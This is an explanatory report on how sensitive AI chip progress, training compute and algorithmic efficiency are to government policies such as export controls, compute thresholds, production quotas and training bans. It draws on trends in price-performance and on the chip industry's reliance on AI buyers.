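# How Sensitive AI Hardware and Algorithmic Progress Are to Policy

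## The inputs to AI progress and the policies that act on them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve partly because developers train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find ways to use it more efficiently. Governments already intervene in the supply and use of computing power. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022, the European Union places extra obligations on developers of models trained with a very large amount of computation, and both subsidise chip manufacturing. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to go further and slow or pause AI development.

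The sensitivity of AI progress to policy depends on how much of the activity behind it would continue under a policy, and for how long. The answer may differ for chips, the amount of computing in use and algorithms. Suppose a government barred developers from using more computation to train one model than the largest models have taken so far. Chip designers would still have the next processor half finished, data centre owners could keep running existing models for customers, and researchers would still have ideas and machines to test them on. But chip orders might fall once the largest buyers had less use for new chips, and researchers might find that an idea that looks good in a small test needs a large one to confirm it.

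### Where growth in compute comes from

"Compute" means the computing that developers use to build or run AI. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures the total amount of computing, while FLOP/s (operations per second) measures the rate.

Rules can set thresholds for the total computation used to train a model or for the speed of a computing cluster. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations and single-site clusters of chips capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes both thresholds. A cluster exactly at the second threshold, running at full speed, would reach the first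 in just under twelve days. Real training runs fall well short of a chip's rated speed. At 30 percent of that speed, a figure Sastry and colleagues use in their cost estimate, the same job would take about 39 days.

The compute that goes into a model is roughly a product of three things:

training compute (FLOP) = spending on chips ($) × price-performance (FLOP/s per $) × time in use (s)

Price-performance, the operations per second that an inflation-adjusted dollar of chips buys, has improved steadily but explains only a small part of the growth in training compute. Sastry and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable AI systems doubles about every six months, while price-performance doubles every two to two and a half years. Cheaper operations therefore account for at most one of every four doublings in compute. The rest came from bigger budgets and longer training runs.

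Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks the inputs to AI, splits the growth in training compute into physical factors instead of monetary ones. Among the largest models since 2018, chip speed rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of the training run 1.53-fold, while total training compute rose about 4.2-fold. The three factors multiply to only about 3.6 because figures are missing for some models. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40 percent of the growth and faster chips for a little over a quarter. Chip speed differs from price-performance, since a faster chip may also cost more.

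Policy affects the quality of chips and the number of chips differently. Better chips come from years of research into design and manufacturing, much of which phone and PC makers help fund. The number of chips depends on this year's budgets and existing factory capacity. A government that stopped AI companies from buying chips would reduce the number almost at once. Whether it would also delay the next generation of chips depends on how much of the research AI buyers finance.

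Annual chip production also differs from the stock of chips already in place. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales had always grown 2.5-fold a year, the last twelve months would account for 60 percent of all capacity ever sold. A complete halt to production would therefore leave today's stock intact, but within a year the world would have less than half the compute it would otherwise have had.

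The time chips spend on a training run is also limited. Epoch AI finds that training runs for frontier language models (the most capable ones at a given date) have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, a limit developers would reach around 2027. Growth in training compute could therefore slow somewhat without any new policy, and measuring a restriction's effect against the old trend would overstate that effect.

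Training is only one use of AI chips. Developers also need experiment compute to test research ideas, and most AI chips run finished models for users. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Most chips would still be useful under a cap on training, which is one reason to doubt that demand for them would collapse.

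### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability. Epoch AI explains it with a curve that plots capability against training compute for one way of building a model. A better method moves the curve to the left, so the same capability takes less compute. The method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed. If an old method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach some test score and a new one needs a quarter of that, the gain is four.

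A developer can also keep training compute at 10^24 FLOP and use the new method to get a model that would have taken 4 × 10^24 FLOP with the old method. Researchers call that larger figure effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

Because the two inputs multiply, so do their annual growth factors. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, a round number from within a very wide range of estimates, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The table shows how fast effective compute would still grow if one input stopped growing, and how long developers would then need to make the gain that used to take a year.

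| Case | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to a 15-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs keep growing | 15x | 1 year |
| Algorithms stop, compute unaffected | 5x | 1.7 years |
| Compute stops, algorithms unaffected | 3x | 2.5 years |
| Compute stops, algorithms slow to 1.5x | 1.5x | 6.7 years |

The last two rows contain the main dispute. Both describe a government that freezes training compute completely. In one case a year's worth of progress takes two and a half years, in the other almost seven, and the only difference is whether algorithms go on improving at their old pace once compute stops growing. (The 1.5 is an illustration; nobody has measured it.)

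There are two main reasons to expect algorithmic progress to slow if compute is frozen. First, researchers need compute to test which ideas work, and Sastry and colleagues add that some insights may appear only at large scale. Second, some methods are scale-dependent innovations, which yield larger gains when more compute is used. Epoch AI suggests that a handful of these may account for much of the efficiency gain that researchers have measured. If so, part of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from applying a few old ones to ever larger models, and a freeze on compute would end those gains.

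A restriction might also speed up algorithmic progress, since developers who cannot buy more chips would put more effort into using the ones they have efficiently. Sastry and colleagues raise this possibility but discount it because the incentive to save compute is already very strong.

The definition counts anything that reduces the amount of compute needed, including better training data. Epoch AI argues that better data, rather than better algorithms in the ordinary sense, may be responsible for most of the improvement. A rule against publishing or using certain algorithms would not affect the gains from data.

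Falling compute requirements also let developers with modest resources reach a capability that a leading model already has. This is catch-up progress, as opposed to frontier progress. The compute needed to match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, falls every year, even as the compute used to train the best current model rises. A cap on the largest training runs affects frontier progress but does little to slow catch-up progress, which happens in training runs below the cap.

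### The levers

Governments have used or considered six kinds of measure.

- Export controls bar sales to particular countries, as the US rules of October 2022 did for the chips most relevant to AI and for advanced chipmaking equipment bound for China.
- Training compute thresholds attach a duty or a prohibition to any model above a set number of FLOP, such as the 10^25 in the EU's AI Act, which Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, expected to cover three or four systems when they wrote.
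- Limits on chip production cap the output of AI chips, and could apply to leading-edge logic (processors from the newest manufacturing processes, which phones and PCs also contain), to high-bandwidth memory or HBM (stacked memory that sits beside the processor), or to advanced packaging (the step that joins the two, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC calls CoWoS).
- Limits on data centres restrict construction, permits or electricity supply for the buildings that house the chips.
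- Research restrictions forbid or control certain AI research, whatever compute it uses.
- Subsidies push the other way: the US and the EU have each committed about $50 billion to semiconductors, and public programmes such as the US National AI Research Resource give academics access to computing.

An input's sensitivity to one of these policies depends on several things. One is the size of the effect, compared with what would have happened without the policy. Another is how long the effect takes to appear. A threshold restricts a developer as soon as it plans a larger run, while a cut in chip research might have no visible effect for years, until the product that the research would have led to fails to arrive. Sensitivity also includes side effects on the other input, such as the slowdown or redirection of algorithmic work described above.

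Two of the proposals that Sastry and colleagues discuss differ mainly in how easily they can be reversed. Under a compute quota, regulators would limit how much AI compute manufacturers may produce each year. Prices would rise and chipmakers would invest less in new factories. Because a factory takes years and many billions of dollars to build, lifting the quota might bring no extra chips for several years. Under a compute reserve, governments would instead buy most or all leading AI chips at market prices and decide when to release them. In one version, they would fill half of every order and hold back the rest for at least six months. Manufacturers would still have a reason to expand, so governments could increase the supply of compute quickly, but the public would bear a large upfront cost and the stored chips would lose value as better ones appeared.

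If the inputs to a restricted activity keep improving during the restriction, developers may recover much of the lost progress soon after it ends. This possibility is known as overhang.

### Why compute looks like the easier target

Most proposals to restrain AI development target compute. Sastry and colleagues make the standard case for this, arguing that compute has four properties that data, algorithms and skilled people largely lack.

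AI computing power is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings with conspicuous power and cooling equipment. In early 2024, for example, a cluster of 20,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, would have drawn more than 25 megawatts. According to Epoch AI, the largest single data centre had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025, with the record doubling every seven months. Owners could still hide a facility underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite images of a data centre do not show which computations it is running.

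Computing power is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Two users cannot have the same processing time, while a published algorithm can spread to any number of people at almost no cost. Computing power is also quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, but they have no comparable way to measure the talent of a research team.

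Few companies supply AI hardware. TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Sastry and colleagues reported that Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for data-centre AI chip designs, but that figure is becoming outdated. By the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom was shipping about 800,000 TPUs, the AI processors that Google designed with it, which Epoch AI equates to two million H100s. TSMC manufactures TPUs too, so the supply chain still depends on TSMC and ASML.

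Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties and give no other input a high rating on any of them. Data and algorithms score low for detectability, for instance, and talent scores low for quantifiability. These ratings are judgements made without a scoring procedure, and several of the people who made them worked at OpenAI. In their summary of the paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion about the OpenAI affiliations "healthy". Algorithms can also be controlled to some extent, since a company can keep a method secret until someone publishes or steals it. Leading developers disclose much less about their methods than they did in 2019. Algorithms may therefore be somewhat easier to contain than the usual contrast with chips implies, at least while a few companies hold the important ones.

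Sastry and colleagues also say that control over compute works best while a dangerous capability takes a great deal of compute, compute is expensive, and using it requires a large data centre. Control becomes less effective as algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed, better price-performance makes compute cheaper, and developers find ways to split one training run across many sites. Some systems never needed a great deal of compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took.

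All four properties bear on whether a government can find, count and withhold compute, but they don't show how withholding it would affect AI progress. A compute cap could be simple to enforce and still delay AI progress only slightly if algorithms kept improving threefold a year without new chips. Research restrictions would act directly on algorithmic progress, which a compute cap might miss, but they would be harder to enforce because inspectors would have far less to look for.

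## How fast chips improved before and after AI became a main customer

Chips became faster and cheaper for decades before AI developers bought many of them. That period is the closest thing to a test of whether chips would keep improving if a government cut off AI demand. The test is rough because the chips, the buyers and the measurements have all changed since.

### Price-performance with few AI buyers and with many

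Most AI computing runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first developed to draw images for computer games. Epoch AI collected the price and speed of 470 GPU models that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021, most of them for graphics. It found that speed per dollar grew about 33 percent a year, doubling every 2.46 years (95 percent confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). It measured speed in operations on 32-bit numbers, the usual format in consumer software.

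For the 26 GPUs in the set that machine learning researchers commonly used, the doubling time was 2.07 years, with an interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years. The difference from the full set could reflect AI demand, but the interval is wide enough that it may be chance. Epoch AI also suggests that AI laboratories spent more over time and moved from middling GPUs to the best ones, which would steepen the trend even if the chips themselves improved no faster.

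Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, when AI buyers dominated the market for these chips. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the total spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation. The estimate is uncertain because it covers only three years with one big product change in the middle, and its 90 percent interval runs from 36 to 66 percent. But a longer comparison gives the same rate. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300, which reached buyers in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016, which is also growth of about 49 percent a year.

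The two Epoch AI series measure different things. The older one counts every GPU model equally, while the newer one gives more weight to chips that sold well. The newer one also multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the number of bits scores no better. Unlike the older series, it includes gains from circuits built for AI.

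Measured price-performance also depends on how chips are priced. Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, but values Nvidia's at the sale price, which includes a large profit margin. When AI demand is strong, Nvidia can charge more, which lowers measured price-performance. A collapse in demand could therefore raise measured price-performance for a while even if the chips themselves had not improved.

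*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) applies one method to the whole period from 2007 to 2025. It finds that performance per dollar rose 31 percent a year for 32-bit numbers and 41 percent for 16-bit numbers, which AI developers prefer. Adjusting prices for inflation, which the paper does not do, would add a few percentage points to these rates.

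| Chips | Period | Performance measure | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs, mostly for graphics (Epoch AI) | 2006–2021 | 32-bit operations | 33% | 2.5 years |
| 26 GPUs used in machine learning (Epoch AI) | 2006–2021 | 32-bit operations | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2007–2025 | 32-bit operations, with AI circuits once available | 31% | 2.5 years |
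| Nvidia data-centre GPUs (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2007–2025 | 16-bit operations, with AI circuits once available | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 24 AI chips, weighted by spending (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | Operations × bits | 49% | 1.7 years |

The comparison supports only fairly modest conclusions. Price-performance rose by about a third a year when AI developers bought few chips, and probably by 40 to 50 percent a year once designers built chips for them. Suppose AI demand caused the whole difference between 33 and 49 percent a year, and a restriction removed that difference. Chips would still improve at the older rate, but a dollar would buy about 30 percent less computing after three years than it otherwise would have, and about 70 percent less after ten.

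Before AI became a main customer, sales of games, PCs and phones paid for improvements in chips, and chipmakers could expect those sales to grow. So chips can improve without AI buyers when other buyers pay for the research. An industry that had reorganised itself around AI and then lost those orders would be in a different position, and the data include no year like that.

### Improvements that came before AI and improvements made for it

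The oldest source of improvement is the shrinking of transistors, the switches that make up a chip. Smaller transistors help every kind of processor, and manufacturers were shrinking them long before anyone trained a large neural network. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that 32-bit speed doubled about every 2.3 years both for GPUs in general and for 47 chips common in machine learning, although the machine learning chips were faster at any given date.

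AI chips improved faster by using shorter numbers and specialized circuits. Neural networks work well enough with less precise arithmetic, and a circuit for 16-bit numbers is smaller and faster than one for 32-bit numbers. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016. A year later it introduced Tensor Cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers together, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's running time. The first version multiplied two four-by-four blocks in one clock cycle, performing 64 multiply-and-add steps. Epoch AI estimates that 16-bit arithmetic on such circuits runs on average about eight times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip. That is three doublings, which would have taken about seven years at the older pace.

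Better design can make chips faster even without better manufacturing. According to the magazine Asterisk, the third generation of Google's AI processors, called TPUs, performed two to four times as many operations per second as Nvidia's V100, although Google used an older manufacturing process with larger transistors.

AI demand also made some chips worse at other work. Scientists who simulate physical systems often need 64-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that Nvidia's best 64-bit performance peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since, as the company has used the space on its chips for AI. AMD kept more 64-bit circuits, and its top GPU of 2025 is about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic. So some of the apparent acceleration came from shifting chip space from other work to AI, and the industry might partly reverse that shift if it lost its AI customers.

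Many of the chip improvements made for AI can happen only once. Designers have already halved the length of numbers three times, from 32 bits to 4, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider further gains of this kind implausible. A halt in AI orders would end the search for more such improvements, but it would not undo those already made. Any company could still make chips with Tensor Cores or similar units.

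Memory and packaging fall in between. Nvidia began using high-bandwidth memory in its data-centre GPUs in 2016, while its graphics cards kept a cheaper kind. This more than doubled the speed at which its best data-centre chips could exchange data with memory, from 333 to 732 gigabytes per second. But the new memory was expensive, and memory bandwidth per dollar has grown only about 8 percent a year since 2007. Joining several processors in one product is an older idea. Nvidia put two GPUs on one board in 2012, with a slow link between them. It returned to the idea with Blackwell, using a much faster link, because a single processor had come close to the largest size that chipmaking machines can print. AI buyers are the customers for whom the expensive versions of both technologies are worth buying, though they did not create either technology.

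### How much of the growth in compute comes from better chips

Because price-performance and spending multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by logarithms. If training compute grows fivefold a year and price-performance grows 1.33-fold, better chips supply

ln 1.33 / ln 5 = 0.29 / 1.61 ≈ 18 percent

of the growth. With the recent rate of 1.49-fold, they supply about 25 percent. The rest is mostly money and the number of chips it buys, together with longer training runs, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the growth since 2018.

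Actual spending figures suggest a larger role for better chips. Longterm Wiki reproduces an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training 45 frontier models, including electricity and wear on chips, rose 2.4-fold a year. For compute to grow by a factor of 4.2 to 5 a year on that budget, compute per dollar must have grown by a factor of 1.7 to 2.1 a year, well above any rate in the table. This is a rough estimate because the periods do not match exactly. Much of the gap may come from developers' move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic on special circuits, which Epoch AI estimates gave a roughly tenfold gain. Spread over seven years, that is a factor of 1.4 a year. Epoch AI also has weak evidence that developers have kept their chips busier, which would contribute another factor of 1.1 a year. By this estimate, better chips and better use of them supplied 40 to 45 percent of past growth in compute,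 but a good part of that came from the one-time switch to 16-bit arithmetic.

Restricting purchases would slow the growth of training compute more than a halt in chip improvement would. At fivefold annual growth, developers get ten times as much training compute in about 17 months. If chips stopped improving and everything else carried on, the same gain would take 21 to 23 months. It would take six to eight years if chips kept improving but a rule froze budgets and the length of training runs.

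These shares will change once training runs stop getting longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the computing power of the clusters used for frontier training grows about 2.4-fold a year, and the world's stock of Nvidia computing power about 2.3-fold. Once run lengths level off, frontier compute can outgrow the world's stock only if leading developers take a growing share of that stock. If growth settles at 2.4-fold, price-performance will supply between a third and nearly half of that growth, making chip progress more important to AI than it has been so far.

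### Improvement with time or with production

Whether chips would keep improving without AI orders depends on why they improve at all. Two standard models give different answers. The first generalises Moore's law, the observation by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the general version, cost falls by a steady percentage each year, whatever anyone produces:

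cost = B × e^(−m × t)

Here t is time, m is the rate of improvement and B is a constant. The other model goes back to Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft costs in 1936. He proposed that cost falls with experience, measured by cumulative production x, which is everything the industry has made so far:

cost = B × x^(−w)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost per unit by the same percentage. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things.

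Recent AI chips can illustrate how Moore's law and Wright's law differ. If price-performance rises 49 percent a year while cumulative production of AI computing capacity grows 2.5-fold, the Wright's law exponent w is ln 1.49 / ln 2.5, or about 0.44, and each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 26 percent. If a restriction then holds annual production at its current level, price-performance still improves 49 percent a year under Moore's law. Under Wright's law, it improves about 23 percent in the first year, 15 percent in the second and 11 percent in the third, because each year's output is a smaller fraction of the cumulative total. If production stops, there is no improvement under Wright's law.

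The result depends heavily on what counts as production. If the useful experience comes from making AI chips, a halt to AI orders stops the learning. If most of it comes from manufacturing small transistors, every phone processor adds to it, and losing AI orders removes only part of the growth in experience. The size of that part depends on AI's share of the industry's orders.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer. For each technology, they fitted each law to the data up to a past year, then compared its forecasts of later costs with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The results were close because production of nearly every technology had grown exponentially. When production grows by a steady percentage each year,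 a cost that follows Wright's law also falls by a steady percentage each year, so the two laws give the same forecasts. Nagy and colleagues also tried a model that combined time and production, which fitted past data well but forecast badly.

Nagy and colleagues point out that separating the laws requires technologies whose production did not grow exponentially, and their database had too few. A sudden halt in AI orders would interrupt exponential growth in production, so decades of excellent data offer little guidance on how it would affect chip progress, which is what a policymaker would ask.

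The AI boom gives a partial test in the opposite direction. Production of AI chips sped up sharply in 2023. Under Wright's law, price-performance should then have improved faster, while under Moore's law it should have kept improving at the same rate. The rate of improvement from 2023 to 2025 was higher than the long-run rate for GPUs. But price-performance hardly moved during the steepest part of the boom and jumped only when Blackwell arrived, and Nvidia must have begun designing Blackwell before most of the boom's sales. The timing fits an explanation in which revenue funds research that improves chips years later, which neither law describes.

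### The rising research effort behind Moore's law

Chipmakers have needed more and more researchers to keep Moore's law going. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper treats a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Since density kept growing at a steady rate while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, their productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its old level, or by about 7 percent a year over four decades.

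Research effort is measured here as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, and Intel accounts for much of that spending. The blog Nintil therefore examined whether the decline in research productivity reflects the difficulty of improving chips or Intel's own troubles. Counting only TSMC and the firms that make chipmaking equipment, it found that effort still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015, so productivity also declined in this sample.

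Developers benefit from proportional improvements in chips, and each one takes more research than the last. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to measuring progress in proportional terms. A doubling today adds millions of times more density than a doubling did in 1970, so perhaps it is unsurprising that it takes more people. That is a fair objection to the phrase "harder to find", but it doesn't change how much research each proportional improvement takes.

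The formula's prediction falls between those of Moore's law and Wright's law. If the loss of AI revenue froze research effort at its present level, chips would keep improving, but the annual rate of improvement would shrink by about 7 percent each year, halving in roughly ten years. If companies cut research by a third, the rate would drop by a third once the affected products were due. The size of the slowdown would therefore depend heavily on whether chipmakers cut research or kept funding it at a loss while they waited for demand to return.

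Companies also benefit from research that others pay for. Nintil notes that AMD raised the speed of its desktop processors about sixfold between 2016 and 2020, while Intel raised the speed of its own only 1.5-fold despite spending far more on research. TSMC made AMD's chips with processes that its other customers helped pay for. AI chip designers could likewise rely for some time on advances that phone makers finance.

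### Physical limits

Chip improvement may slow regardless of what governments do. An Asterisk article from the early months of GPT-4 describes two obstacles to smaller transistors. The first is that a very small transistor takes so little energy to switch that heat, the random motion of molecules, can flip it by accident. A 2015 estimate puts this limit at a gate (the part that turns the current on and off) 4 to 5 nanometres long, which the industry might reach by 2030. The second is that manufacturers print circuits with ultraviolet light, which cannot draw features much smaller than its wavelength. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's international planning roadmap, expected printing to reach its limit around 2029.

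Cost may have become an obstacle much earlier. The consultancy International Business Strategies, whose figures Asterisk uses, estimates that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has risen since. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's series, in which 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years up to 2021. Either transistors became cheaper than the consultancy estimates, or designers kept getting more performance out of each one. If the estimate is right, most of the improvement in performance per dollar for over a decade has come from better design, and little from cheaper transistors.

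Memory is improving more slowly than processors. Over twenty years, peak processor speed rose about 90,000-fold and memory bandwidth only 30-fold, so fast processors spend much of their time waiting for data. Asterisk calculated that if memory kept improving at its old pace and training runs could take no more than twice as long, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030. Training compute actually grew by more than that in less than a year, because engineers had adopted high-bandwidth memory, algorithms that fetch data less often and much larger clusters. Forecasts based on physical limits often miss such changes because they assume engineers will keep using the same methods.

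The remaining options include stacking transistors in layers, which Asterisk expected to raise density at least tenfold by 2030, and more specialised circuits, which might add as much as another factor of ten. Optical switches and other replacements for the transistor are much further from the market. Most of these options cost more than shrinking transistors used to. High-bandwidth memory, for example, cost about $120 per gigabyte when Asterisk wrote, against $3 for ordinary memory, and heat made it difficult to stack more than twelve layers. Makers of phones and PCs have little reason to pay such prices. If shrinking slows, more progress will have to come from specialised circuits, stacked memory and advanced packaging, so chip progress will depend more on AI buyers than the record before 2021 suggests.

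## How much of the chip industry depends on AI buyers

A fall in AI orders would reduce demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) much more than demand for processors, because phone and PC makers buy processors from the same production lines as AI companies but buy almost no HBM. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took over 90 percent of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 12 percent of leading-edge logic capacity.

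### AI's share of each part

Epoch AI estimated supply and demand separately. To estimate demand, it inferred chip sales from company revenue, added unsold stock for Nvidia and AMD, and multiplied the total by the silicon, memory and packaging that each chip needs. To estimate the supply of logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from its 3 to 5 nanometre processes by an estimated price per wafer (the disc of silicon that manufacturers cut into chips), then added about a tenth for other manufacturers. The nanometre figures name generations of technology, not sizes. It based packaging supply on analysts' estimates of TSMC's capacity, and HBM supply on the memory maker Micron's figure of $35 billion for the 2025 market.

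Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a later and more detailed version, puts the four companies' share of packaging at 80 to 85 percent after TSMC expanded its capacity during 2025, and their share of logic at about 11 percent. These figures only approximate AI's share. Epoch AI notes that the remainder includes unused capacity and AI chips from Chinese and smaller designers. Conversely, some of the four companies' chips go into scientific supercomputers. By any of these figures, though, AI designers were the main customers for packaging and HBM and minor customers for logic.

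AI's share of logic chip production is now rising quickly. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that AI will take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Nvidia, Google and Amazon are all moving their main AI chips to 3 nm at about the same time, while some phone makers are moving to 2 nm.

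Much of the jump from 12 to 60 percent comes from a change of measure. Chiam and colleagues include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers and leave out the 4 and 5 nm processes, where other customers took most of the output in 2025. Based on the wafer counts in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, 3 nm wafers made up 37 percent of all 3 to 5 nm wafers in 2025, so 60 percent of 3 nm output would be roughly 22 percent of the total. If AI designers keep using about as many 4 and 5 nm wafers as in 2025, their share of all 3 to 5 nm wafers would be roughly 30 percent. AI's share of leading-edge logic may therefore have more than doubled in a year, though other buyers would still take most of the output.

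### Company revenue and research budgets

Chipmakers fund research from all their revenue, so AI's share of wafers doesn't show how much research AI buyers pay for. Nvidia depends most heavily on AI. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue, or 93 percent, came from data centres. Its operating expenses, which cover research, sales and administration, were $9.2 billion.

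The rest of Nvidia's business brought in $8.2 billion. At the company's average gross margin of 75 percent, those sales would leave about $6 billion after production costs, a third less than current operating expenses. Nvidia could not support its present research on that income for long, but it could draw on its profits for a while, since it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter, three times its operating expenses.

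TSMC has a broader customer base. It spent NT$246 billion (about $8 billion) on research in 2025, 21 percent more than in 2024, while its revenue rose 32 percent. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026), also published by SemiAnalysis, puts TSMC's 2025 revenue at $122 billion and the share from smartphones at 29 percent. Phone chips thus brought in about $35 billion, over four times the research budget. But TSMC also spent more than $41 billion on factories and equipment that year, which phone revenue could not have covered. Without AI orders, TSMC could still afford its research but would have much less reason to expand its factories.

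According to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, high-performance computing supplied 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones 21 percent. TSMC's high-performance computing category includes PC processors and ordinary servers, so AI's share is lower. The smartphone share has shrunk because AI sales grew faster. Phone chips still brought in about $9.8 billion that quarter, more than in an average quarter of 2025. In its annual report, TSMC argues that having many kinds of customers (it had 534 customers in 2025) smooths out swings in demand, but that protection weakens as one category comes to dominate its revenue.

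Memory makers depend on AI through ordinary memory as well as HBM. SK hynix (2026), one of the three main HBM producers, reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won, about $78 billion, for the third quarter of 2026, with an operating margin of 80 percent. HBM can account for only part of that revenue, since VoxBooster, a website that collects industry statistics, cites an estimate of $54.6 billion for the entire HBM market in 2026. The estimate is second-hand but consistent with Micron's figure of $35 billion for 2025.

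Ordinary memory has become very profitable, partly because of AI. AI servers contain a lot of it, and HBM takes up production lines that could otherwise make more ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory. Their figures imply that HBM makes up about 9 percent of the memory bits demanded in 2026, so it would take more than a fifth of the wafers.

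### A ban on training and a wider ban

How far AI chip orders would fall depends on what a government banned. It might prohibit large training runs but let companies keep running existing models for customers (inference). Deloitte projects that inference will take two-thirds of AI compute in 2026, according to VoxBooster. If so, a ban on all training and experiments would free at most a third of the installed chips, and a ban on only the largest runs would free fewer.

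Most use of AI chips would continue, but orders for new ones could still fall sharply. Owners of the freed chips could use them for inference instead of buying more. Orders also depend on how fast use grows. The stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, so 60 percent of it is less than a year old, and buyers will match last year's purchases only if they need 60 percent more capacity than they have now.

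The table shows what this means for orders, assuming that training used a third of the stock, that no chips wear out and that buyers already had all the chips they wanted. It measures orders in computing capacity; spending would grow more slowly because each dollar buys more capacity every year.

| Case | Orders in the first year (previous year = 100) | Orders in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| No ban, use grows 2.5x a year | 250 | 625 |
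| Training ban, inference grows 2.5x a year | 110 | 420 |
| Training ban, inference grows 2x a year | 55 | 220 |
| Training ban, inference grows 1.5x a year | 0 | 85 |
| Training ban, inference stops growing | 0 | 0 |

If inference kept growing at its old pace after a training ban, it would absorb the chips freed from training in just over five months, and the industry would soon recover. But Chiam and colleagues attribute the recent surge in use partly to better models, and a ban would stop further improvements. If use grew only 50 percent a year, buyers would need no new chips for a year, even with every existing AI service still open.

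In practice, shortages would make the fall smaller. A Chinese-language report on SK hynix's October earnings call (董 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*) quotes managers as saying that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as the company could supply. Many of those customers would take chips or memory that others no longer needed. But some of them may want the memory for training, so a ban would also reduce this unmet demand.

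A wider ban that closed AI services, or barred companies from buying AI chips, would remove almost all AI orders, however popular the services were. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, said chipmakers "would feel it quickly" even if AI laboratories only slowed development of new models.

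### Which parts would keep improving

Some people expect chips to keep improving without AI orders, because phones, PCs and scientific computing supported the industry before AI did. Others reply that AI companies now pay for most of the improvements that matter to AI. A wide ban would test both views, because the industry would then depend on its other buyers alone.

| Part | AI buyers' share | Other buyers | Likely course under a wide ban |
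|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | 11–12% in 2025, perhaps 30% in 2026 | Phones, PCs, ordinary servers | Next process arrives, later ones slow down |
| HBM | Over 90% in 2025 | Few | Development largely stops; ordinary memory continues |
| CoWoS packaging | 80% to over 90% in 2025 | Few | Work on very large packages stops; phone packaging continues |
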